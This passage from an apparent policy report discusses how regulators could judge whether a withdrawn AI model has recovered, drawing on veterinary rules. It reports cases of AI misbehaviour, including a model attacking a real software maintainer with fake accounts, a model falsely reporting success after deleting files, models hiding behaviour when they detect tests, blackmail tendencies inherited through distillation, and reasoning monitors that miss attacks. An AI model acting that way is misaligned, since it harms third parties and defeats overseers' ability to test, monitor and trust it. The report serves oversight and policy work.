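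None of the three appears to give state officials a procedure for withdrawing a model, which explains why none contains a test for letting one return. They could still provide evidence to whoever decides whether a model can return. An annual auditor would know whether a developer habitually skipped its own tests, and incident reports could show that a repaired fault had come back.

Reporting deadlines vary a great deal:

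| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
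| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| California's self-driving rules | A police notice that a car broke traffic law | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |

The EU's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems will probably have little effect before the rules on those systems begin in December 2027. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Developers that have signed it also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 5 days.

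The AI Act's fifteen-day deadline for reporting an incident is long when users are sharing a way past a model's safeguards. WOAH does not give countries that long to report foot-and-mouth disease in territory that was free of it. But a developer may need several days to establish whether its model caused the harm, so the AI Act lets companies send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later.

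SB 53 also covers some incidents in which nobody has been hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They do not have to report deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it. WOAH makes a similar exception for virus kept in a secure laboratory.

Once an incident is reported, investigators depend on what the company has kept. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. California's self-driving rules require companies to keep sensor data for three years, covering at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum does not include what a car does after the first impact, which was the part of the accident that Cruise left out.

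## What evidence could show that an AI system has recovered?

Suppose a company withdrew an AI model for deleting a customer's files and then reporting that all was well. To get a restricted system like this back in use, a developer might claim that the reported failure no longer occurs, that its cause is gone, or that similar failures are rare. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
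|---|---|---|
| The failure no longer occurs | Many runs of the same task, with variations, in which the repaired model leaves the files alone | The model may delete files in a task nobody tried |
| The cause is gone | An explanation of the failure, and an experiment in which removing the suspected cause stops it | Other causes may have contributed |
| Similar failures are rare | A large number of ordinary sessions, with monitoring that reliably catches failures | The sessions may not include the conditions that set the failure off |

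A session here is one complete task or conversation. The developer can often prove one claim without the others. If the developer removed the model's ability to delete anything, the failure would stop, but nobody would know why the model had deleted things or what else it might do.

To show that the failure no longer occurs, the developer should run both the faulty version and the repaired version through the same tests. If the faulty version passes, the tests don't provoke the failure, so a pass by the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked.

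### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used with Anthropic's public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

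In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). A mistake by the institute contributed to the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended approach, so the model could hardly have succeeded without breaking the rules.

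AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Both used replays, in which researchers restart a model from a saved point in the record of an incident, sometimes after editing what the model sees. A simulator replaces the outside world, so the model cannot do damage.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the task. When researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might suffer, the rate fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a kind of "momentum". Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays.

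*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AISI's researchers edited Mythos 5's notes on its own progress just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

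With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, yet it went on attacking. A regulator who had only interviewed the model would have been badly misled about its conduct.

The institute then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack an unrelated software project. Each model attempted each exercise several times.

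| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
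| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. But a model can have a low attack rate for reasons other than being safe. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome them. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit of the text it could hold in memory before the exercise ended. OpenAI's next two models in the table had higher rates than GPT-5.5. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that trend in September. A developer therefore can't offer a newer version as proof of recovery simply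 because it is newer.

The results also depend heavily on the scenario. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In a simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Those two newer models scored 1 per cent or less on AISI's exercises, but they often continued the July attack when AISI restarted them in the middle of it. A developer could truthfully report any of these results, so a regulator should choose the scenarios, or at least ask for all the results.

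### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, but AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The researchers could read the reasoning each model wrote as it worked. In just 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that somebody was testing its behaviour. Anthropic's later models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 answered correctly 45 per cent of the time, and the later models did better.

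This evaluation awareness can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in 0.5 per cent of runs, a twentieth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

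A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may instead behave worse than it would in real use, because it may conclude that it can't hurt anyone. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate may be higher than it would be in real use. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while stating that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real.

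Bad test results deserve more weight than good ones. Vets can largely trust a negative blood test once they know how often it misses an infection. An AI tester must also estimate how often the model recognized the test and how that changed its behavior.

Developers have better measurements of how often models notice tests than of how noticing changes the models' behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity during automated safety tests. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the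 model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

A regulator needs evidence of evaluation invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A developer could look for this by running matched tests, some obviously artificial and others built from records of real work. If the model misbehaved equally rarely in both, its awareness of being tested would matter less. This only works if the realistic tests are convincing, which is difficult to achieve. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that models could tell test scenarios from real use when asked to.

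### Does retraining remove a fault or hide it?

Developers usually correct harmful behavior by training the model further. Retraining might remove the tendency, or it might teach the model to suppress it in situations like those in the training. Passing a test that resembled the training would not show which had happened.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that what Mythos 5 said may have differed from what it did because its training in good behaviour carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the information about its training to check this. If so, more training on questions and answers could improve the model's answers without changing its conduct.

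The model's justifications point to a deeper fault. The researchers identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as a sign that its world was artificial in 12 per cent of its answers. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task.

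Anthropic looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in its models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no single root cause. It did find that more training in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training. This is fairly good evidence that retraining can improve a model's behaviour beyond the exercises it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that the fault has gone, because the model may also have recognised that the separate test was a test.

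An incident can also have a cause outside the model. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as intended. AISI has since committed to running such tests offline until it has stronger controls. That should prevent a repeat, but the model would be just as likely to attack somebody if another customer gave it internet access. When a developer says it has removed the cause, a regulator should ask whether it means the cause of the incident or of the model's behaviour.

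Some repairs treat the symptom rather than the cause. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that it had largely dealt with some child safety weaknesses by changing the standing instructions the model receives on Claude's own website. It was still working on a training fix for later models. The new instructions would not help a business that used the model through another route and wrote its own instructions.

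Even careful removal may not last once other people have a model's weights. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of biological AI models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but it would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do. A tester could also use fine-tuning to check whether retraining had removed a behaviour. If a few examples bring the behaviour back, retraining had probably only suppressed it. Removal is more likely if bringing it back takes as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it.

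Vaccination can mask an infection in animals, but antibody tests can often reveal it. AI researchers have no comparably dependable test for a suppressed fault. They can examine a model's internal activity, but when Anthropic did this for Mythos 5, the results only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

Regulators could still follow the Terrestrial Code, which requires longer waits or extra evidence from countries that keep their vaccinated animals. A developer that retrained its model to stop deleting files would then have to provide more evidence than one that removed the model's access to the delete command. The rule should not be so strict that it discourages retraining, because a retrained model may be much safer, just as vaccination protects animals even though it also masks infection.

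### How many clean sessions are enough?

A claim that failures are rare needs a number. The formula that vets use to plan surveys also works for AI, with sessions in place of animals, the failure rate in place of the design prevalence, and the share of failures that monitoring catches in place of test sensitivity. These are the approximate numbers of clean sessions needed for 95 per cent confidence:

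| Claimed failure rate | If monitoring catches every failure | If monitoring catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million |

All these sessions must be free of failures. To allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to plan for about 47,000 sessions with perfect monitoring.

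A service with 10 million sessions a day could pass quickly, because it would reach 30,000 sessions in less than five minutes. But if it then failed once in every 10,000 sessions, 1,000 sessions a day would go wrong. The regulator would have to choose the acceptable failure rate according to how widely people used the system and how bad each failure would be, since a rate of one in 10,000 is tolerable for spoiled restaurant bookings but too high for deleted hospital records.

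The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions from the same customer tend to be alike, as animals in a herd are. A company might use a model thousands of times to sort the same kind of invoice, and if the first invoice causes no trouble, the rest probably won't either. The correction vets use for similarity within herds gives a rough idea of the effect. If each customer contributed 100 sessions and these were only slightly alike (a ρ of 0.05), 30,000 sessions would provide about as much evidence as 5,000 independent ones, and the developer would need nearly 180,000 to match 30,000 independent ones.

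Opus 5.5's clean record in the AISI exercises has the same limitation. If its 300 runs were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that it attacks in fewer than 1 per cent of such exercises. But the runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If the three attempts at an exercise always had the same result, the upper limit would be 3 per cent.

Misuse is even harder to count, because attackers look for weak points and share whatever works. The failure rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. A system that blocks 99 per cent of attempts may still fail against someone who can try 100 times.

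The biggest difficulty is that ordinary sessions may never include the conditions that set off the failure. Mythos 5 misbehaved during long hacking exercises in which it had an open internet connection and, in the worst case, little chance of succeeding within the rules. Suppose such conditions arise in one session in 100,000, and the model then misbehaves 80 per cent of the time. A developer that monitored 30,000 ordinary sessions would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Testers who recreated the conditions would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing the failure within two runs.

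Targeted testing is therefore far more efficient, for the same reason that vets concentrate on high-risk herds, but testers have to know what to recreate. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but the AISI exercises later produced attack rates of 60 and 8 per cent. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. It has now added one, but expects other gaps remain.

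A model is also more likely to recognise that it is being tested in a recreated scenario than in an ordinary session. Regulators would therefore need both targeted tests, which can show how the model behaves under known dangerous conditions, and monitored use, which can reveal dangerous conditions that nobody thought of.

Even a long run of clean sessions shows that a failure is rare only if the monitor can detect that failure. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its earlier incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the bad conduct. Another type, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no harm was being done.

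Developers can estimate a monitor's sensitivity by planting records of known failures among ordinary records and counting how many it flags. This probably overestimates sensitivity, because developers can plant only failures they already know about.

### What could a waiting period mean?

An AI fault has no incubation period, so keeping the system switched off for a month would produce no evidence of recovery. Regulators could instead require a certain number of monitored sessions without a fault before lifting the remaining restrictions.

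This has advantages, because every session gives the fault another chance to appear, the regulator can work out how many sessions it needs, and the developer earns no credit for leaving the model idle. Early experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, supports the idea. Anthropic tested the model's behaviour for 24 hours, running about a dozen assessments at once, before letting staff use it for autonomous work. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report, reports that the tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only during monitored use inside the company.

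However, a developer could easily inflate the number of sessions by running thousands of trivial conversations in an afternoon. The regulator would have to count only sessions in which the failure could have happened, such as tasks in which the model had permission to delete files. For long tasks, counting hours might work better. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a ten-minute conversation would have ended before anything went wrong.

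Counting use would also favour large companies. A large developer with 1,000 relevant sessions a day would reach 30,000 in a month, while a small one with 100 a day would need ten months. A regulator might reasonably accept weaker proof from the small company, because its failures would affect fewer people.

The most serious objection to monitored use is that it puts somebody at risk. Customers who keep backups might agree to try a model that used to delete files, since they would lose little if the repair failed. But nobody should rely on monitored use to find out whether a model still helps people make biological weapons. For a fault like that, the evidence would have to come from controlled tests, and the regulator would have to either accept the uncertainty about whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test or keep the restriction.

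Some problems also take calendar time to appear, however heavily people use a system:

- **New attacks.** In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that had finished testing its safeguards in January would have had no evidence about it, even from a billion sessions.
- **Rare conditions.** An accounting model may meet its hardest work at the end of the tax year, and a model that answers questions about voting may meet it just before an election.
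- **Late discovery.** One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

The closest AI equivalent to an incubation period is the delay before anybody notices a failure. Regulators could measure how long past failures went unnoticed and monitor a re-admitted system closely for at least that long. But this delay, unlike an incubation period, depends on how hard people look. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and missed a set that included the January incident. It later scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If it had run the larger scan in February, it would probably have discovered the January incident within weeks of its happening.

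A sensible waiting period would therefore require both a minimum amount of relevant use and a minimum number of days. The number of days would be a judgement, as it partly is for animal diseases.

### The safety case

The closest thing in AI to a country's recovery dossier is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a country filling in WOAH's questionnaire, a developer writing a safety case decides what to claim and how to argue for it. This makes it easier to deal with unusual faults, but it also lets the developer word the claim to avoid awkward questions.

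*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how that can happen even in careful work. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both a good understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that tests showed the model did not have both.

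The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests. But they could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming:

- **Harm.** DeepMind did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included any incident that cost more than $1 billion or killed at least 100 people.
- **System.** It was unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
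- **Use.** The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- **Expiry.** DeepMind did not explain what would make the case invalid, although it was working to improve some of the very abilities the case said the model lacked.

The reviewers also challenged the theory behind the argument by looking for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software it had installed sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. A misaligned AI with access to the same kind of system might also be able to cause severe harm without hiding anything.

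A safety case for re-admission could avoid most of these gaps by making a narrower claim. For the model that deleted files, the developer might claim that one named version, with a stated set of tools, deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 accounting tasks. The case would lapse if the developer changed the model or its tools, or if anybody confirmed another such deletion. This claim is much weaker than "the model is safe", but an outsider can check it.

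The developer would also have to address faults that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about known and unknown misalignment, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A re-admission case could use the same division, with tests and replays supporting the argument about the reported fault and monitored use supporting the argument about unreported faults.

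Reviewing a case takes time and access. The DeepMind review took about four months of one person's work, so six people working full time could have finished it in about three weeks. That is close to the 18 days that the US government restricted Fable 5. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and never saw some of the documents they wanted. Anthropic has promised much more access to METR, a nonprofit that is investigating its four incidents. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may tell it confidential information.

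The DeepMind reviewers also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the system is unsafe. Regulators could commission one whenever a developer applies to bring a model back. If the model were Mythos 5.1, the developer might cite its single attempted attack in 300 AISI runs. The counter-case would begin with the 30 per cent rate in Anthropic's own simulation and the model's tendency to continue an attack already under way.

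## What should be restricted: a version, a model family, a use or a developer?

When a model deletes a customer's files, its developer usually has other versions, products and customers that the same fault might affect. These faults spread through shared weights, training and safeguards, so a regulator cannot contain them by drawing a zone on a map and has to set a different kind of boundary.

| Unit | Incident that justifies restricting it | What the restriction can miss | Who bears the cost |
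|---|---|---|---|
| **One version** | A fault specific to that version, such as a classifier weakened by an update | Other versions with the same flaw | That version's customers, who can often switch |
| **A model family** (all models sharing weights or much of their training) | Harmful conduct that probably came from training | Other companies' models trained on its outputs | Customers of every version, including sound ones |
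| **A use or customer group** | Harm that needs a particular tool, subject or kind of user | The same fault in another form | Legitimate users in that field |
| **The developer** | Skipped tests, ignored warnings or misleading reports | Copies and derived models outside its control | All its customers |

Restricting one version causes little disruption, but customers may move to another version with the same fault. Mythos 5.1's nearly clean record in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises is not enough to justify restricting only Mythos 5, because Mythos 5.1 did much worse in Anthropic's simulation of a different incident. When the fault lies in a model's conduct, a regulator should suspect the whole family until each member has passed tests.

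Restricting only one use keeps more of the model's value. The model that deleted files could still answer questions without file access. But if it deleted them because training had taught it to finish tasks by any means, it might also invent test results in a task that involves no files.

Restricting a developer is the most disruptive choice, but it rarely requires withdrawing all of the developer's models. If a company skipped a required test on its newest model, the regulator could stop it from releasing further models while leaving the properly tested ones in use.

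### How a fault passes between models

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so the new model can inherit the old one's faults. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attacks designed against a parent model work better on its fine-tuned children than attacks designed against unrelated models. Faults don't pass from child to parent, but a regulator that finds a fault in the child should still test the parent, in case the fault began there.

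Two models can also acquire the same fault separately if their developers trained them on the same bad examples. Products with different models may rely on the same safeguard classifier, and a trick that defeats it would affect them all.

Distillation is the hardest route to trace. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, often to make a smaller and cheaper model. The student may acquire a known fault from the teacher even if the developer removes every output that shows it.

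### Experiments on inherited traits

Alex Cloud and colleagues found an extreme example of this, which they called subliminal learning. They made a teacher model favour owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the team repeated the experiment with teachers that gave malicious answers. The students became more likely to give dangerous answers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

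Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references to the trait had survived the filtering. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which trait they went with. A later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), supports him. A simple program trained to separate a panda-loving teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

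The researchers had each teacher generate 30,000 sequences and kept 10,000 to train students. They compared these students with others whose teacher had no added preference. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than those for animals. Chess moves also transmitted traits, but less well than numbers did. Among the models, Qwen, from China, showed the largest effect and Ministral, from Europe, showed almost none. Some traits shifted in the opposite direction. For example, Qwen students named elephants less often after learning from a teacher that preferred elephants.

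Harmful behaviour, which matters more to a regulator than a preference for certain animals, can also pass from teacher models to student models. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to give harmful responses in narrow areas such as medical advice, then used them to train student models on harmless questions. A separate model filtered out the teachers' bad answers, but the students still became much more likely to give harmful responses. The harmful tendency passed on just as well in a version where the students wrote all the answers themselves and the teacher only scored their choice of words.

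Subliminal learning mostly fails when teacher and student start from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a preference acts like a constant push on the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar push. Unrelated models represent concepts differently, so the same push has little effect on them.

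Other traits do pass between unrelated models, for reasons researchers do not yet understand. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had started from different weights. The student acquired its teacher's habit of doubting that the year was 2026, and a tendency to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting the 734 examples that mentioned a date had almost no effect on the doubt about the year, but replacing the answers in those examples with other models' answers removed it.

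*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found similar effects between different companies' models. Google's Gemma passed a tendency to blackmail to NVIDIA's Nemotron, and again, deleting the role-playing examples made no difference. Alibaba's Qwen taught Meta's Llama to deny documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government, even though Conmy had removed the 4 training examples, out of 20,000, that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects.

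| Experiment | Starting weights | Trait | Rate without the faulty teacher | Rate after learning from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Weijden and colleagues | Same | Naming Donald Trump as a favourite politician | 0.06% | 78% |
| Askin and colleagues, varied questions | Same | Harmful responses | 6.7% | 58–72% |
| Askin and colleagues, maths problems | Same | Harmful responses | 6.7% | 25–32% |
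| Conmy, Gemma to Nemotron | Different | Blackmail in a test | 5% | 26% |
| Conmy, Qwen to Llama | Different | Denying documented facts | 1% | 35% |

These are some of the strongest results. Conmy also tried to pass Gemma's blackmailing behaviour to a small Qwen model, but it appeared in at most 1 per cent of runs. The training method matters too. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning disappeared when they retrained all the weights. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent with no instructions.

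An inherited trait can also last for many generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to favour owls, used numbers it generated to train a fresh copy of the original model, and repeated this for ten generations. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 per cent to 56 per cent in the first generation, then shrank by an average of about a tenth each generation, reaching 21 per cent in the tenth. The researchers had picked two of their three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable data, so other chains might fade faster.

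When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a preference for them on every question. A tester who tried the model only without those instructions would have cleared it, even though it still favoured owls under its normal instructions. Regulators should therefore test linked models under each set of instructions that customers use.

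Distillation can also help repair a model. Askin and colleagues trained misbehaving student models with a well-behaved teacher model, and the students' rate of harmful responses fell almost to its original level. This is encouraging, but the tests measured only behaviour and could have missed a hidden tendency like the preference for owls.

### Records for tracing a fault

After an outbreak, vets trace animals back towards the source and forward to other farms. To do the same, a developer would need records of:

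- the exact weights, standing instructions, tools and safeguards in each version
- each version's parent, and any teacher whose outputs helped train it
- the datasets used, including which model wrote any artificial examples
- every product, customer and internal team that used each version, with dates
- anyone who received a copy of the weights.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes combining much of this in one document, like a list of ingredients. The document would identify each model by a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Investigators can use a hash to find exact copies, but even slight fine-tuning changes it, so they also need the record of parents and teachers.

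Suppose version 2 of a model deletes files. The records might reveal five connected systems:

| Connected system | Why it might share the fault | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, the parent | The fault may have started there | Run the tests that version 2 failed |
| Version 3, trained further from version 2 | It inherited version 2's weights | Restrict its access to files until it passes |
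| A small model distilled from version 2 | It may have inherited the trait despite filtering | Test it, even if its training data looks clean |
| A customer's fine-tuned copy of version 2 | It inherited version 2's weights | Warn the customer and supply the tests |
| An unrelated model behind the same classifier | The classifier did not cause the deletions | None, unless the fault was in the classifier |

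Outside a single company, such records are often missing. Sites that host public models let people state which model they started from, but according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, this is optional and nobody verifies it. Researchers are developing ways to work out a model's ancestry from the model itself. For example, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a method for tracing a distilled model's outputs to the models it learned from.

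Other studies look for the inherited trait directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares how several datasets from one teacher change a student's weights. The datasets teach different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait leaves nearly the same small change each time, so investigators can look for that change without knowing what the trait is. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that fairly simple text analysis can reveal the subject of some hidden biases in training data. These methods might help a regulator decide where to look, but they are too new to be the only basis for clearing a model.

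### What counts as separation?

A developer that wants to keep part of its business running has to show that the fault cannot cross the boundary. AI has four rough counterparts to veterinary zones and compartments:

| Boundary | Best suited to | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Breaches of one country's law | It knows where users are, and resellers cannot pass on access |
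| Vetted customers | Misuse | It knows who each user is, and records what they do |
| Disabled function | Harmful conduct that needs a particular tool | The model cannot get the same result another way |
| Separate product line | A fault in one set of weights | The other line shares neither the weights nor the suspect training |

Most safety faults do not depend on where the user is, so restricting a system by country is a poor way to contain them. Country restrictions also do not reliably block access, as DeepSeek's partial withdrawal from Italy showed.

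Vetting customers, as the US government did for Mythos 5, works better against misuse but does much less about a model's own conduct.

To disable a function, the developer has to enforce the limit outside the model. Telling the model not to use the function is not enough, since Mythos 5 sometimes failed to follow such an instruction in the institute's replays. Removing the delete command may not be enough either, if the model can write and run a program that overwrites the files. Testers should give the model a task that would be easier if it deleted something, and check whether it still has any way to do so.

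A separate product line is the closest equivalent to a poultry compartment. Inspectors would check its weights, training data and model outputs, much as they check a compartment's birds, feed and vehicles. A new brand name on the same weights would not count as a separate line. The developer also should not train the separate line on the restricted model's outputs, because filtering them may not remove the fault. If the problem was skipped safety tests, separating the lines does not solve it when the same managers run both.

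### Published weights

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's computer. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them, train them further, rename them and pass them on. A separate safeguard classifier works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. The faulty version keeps working even if the developer publishes a repaired one.

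Marking the weights helps only a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers can give a model identifying behaviours or put a distinctive pattern in its weights, but the problem of making these marks survive modification is still unsolved. Even a permanent mark would only help investigators recognise a copy they had already found.

Regulators could still ask hosting sites to remove the model, stop companies from selling services based on it, and warn people who use it. How well this works depends on the fault. Most people running a model that deletes their files would replace it once they knew about the fault, but people who want help with a cyberattack would keep a faulty version because its safeguards fail.

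When a dangerous model's weights are already public, bird flu may be a better guide than foot-and-mouth disease. Authorities can't remove the virus from wild birds, so they concentrate on protecting poultry. Governments may likewise do more good by protecting possible targets, for instance by repairing the software flaws that the model can find.

A regulator that mistakenly returns a restricted model to a company's servers can withdraw it again, but it can't recall weights once they are published. It should therefore require much stronger evidence to approve publishing the weights than to let the company run the model again.

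### Judging the developer

Veterinary rules call for assessing a country's institutions as well as its animals, because importers rely on those institutions to find the next outbreak. The equivalent for AI would be an audit of the developer's safety organisation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would check each company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need confidential access to models, training processes, management records and staff. A serious incident would trigger an additional review.

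If a developer had released a model without a required test, such an audit could check:

- whether staff ran the required tests on other recent models and kept the unfavourable results
- who had the power to delay a release, and whether they had ever used it
- how long safety warnings went unanswered
- whether models used only inside the company received the same scrutiny
- whether the company's reports to the regulator matched its internal records.

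Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

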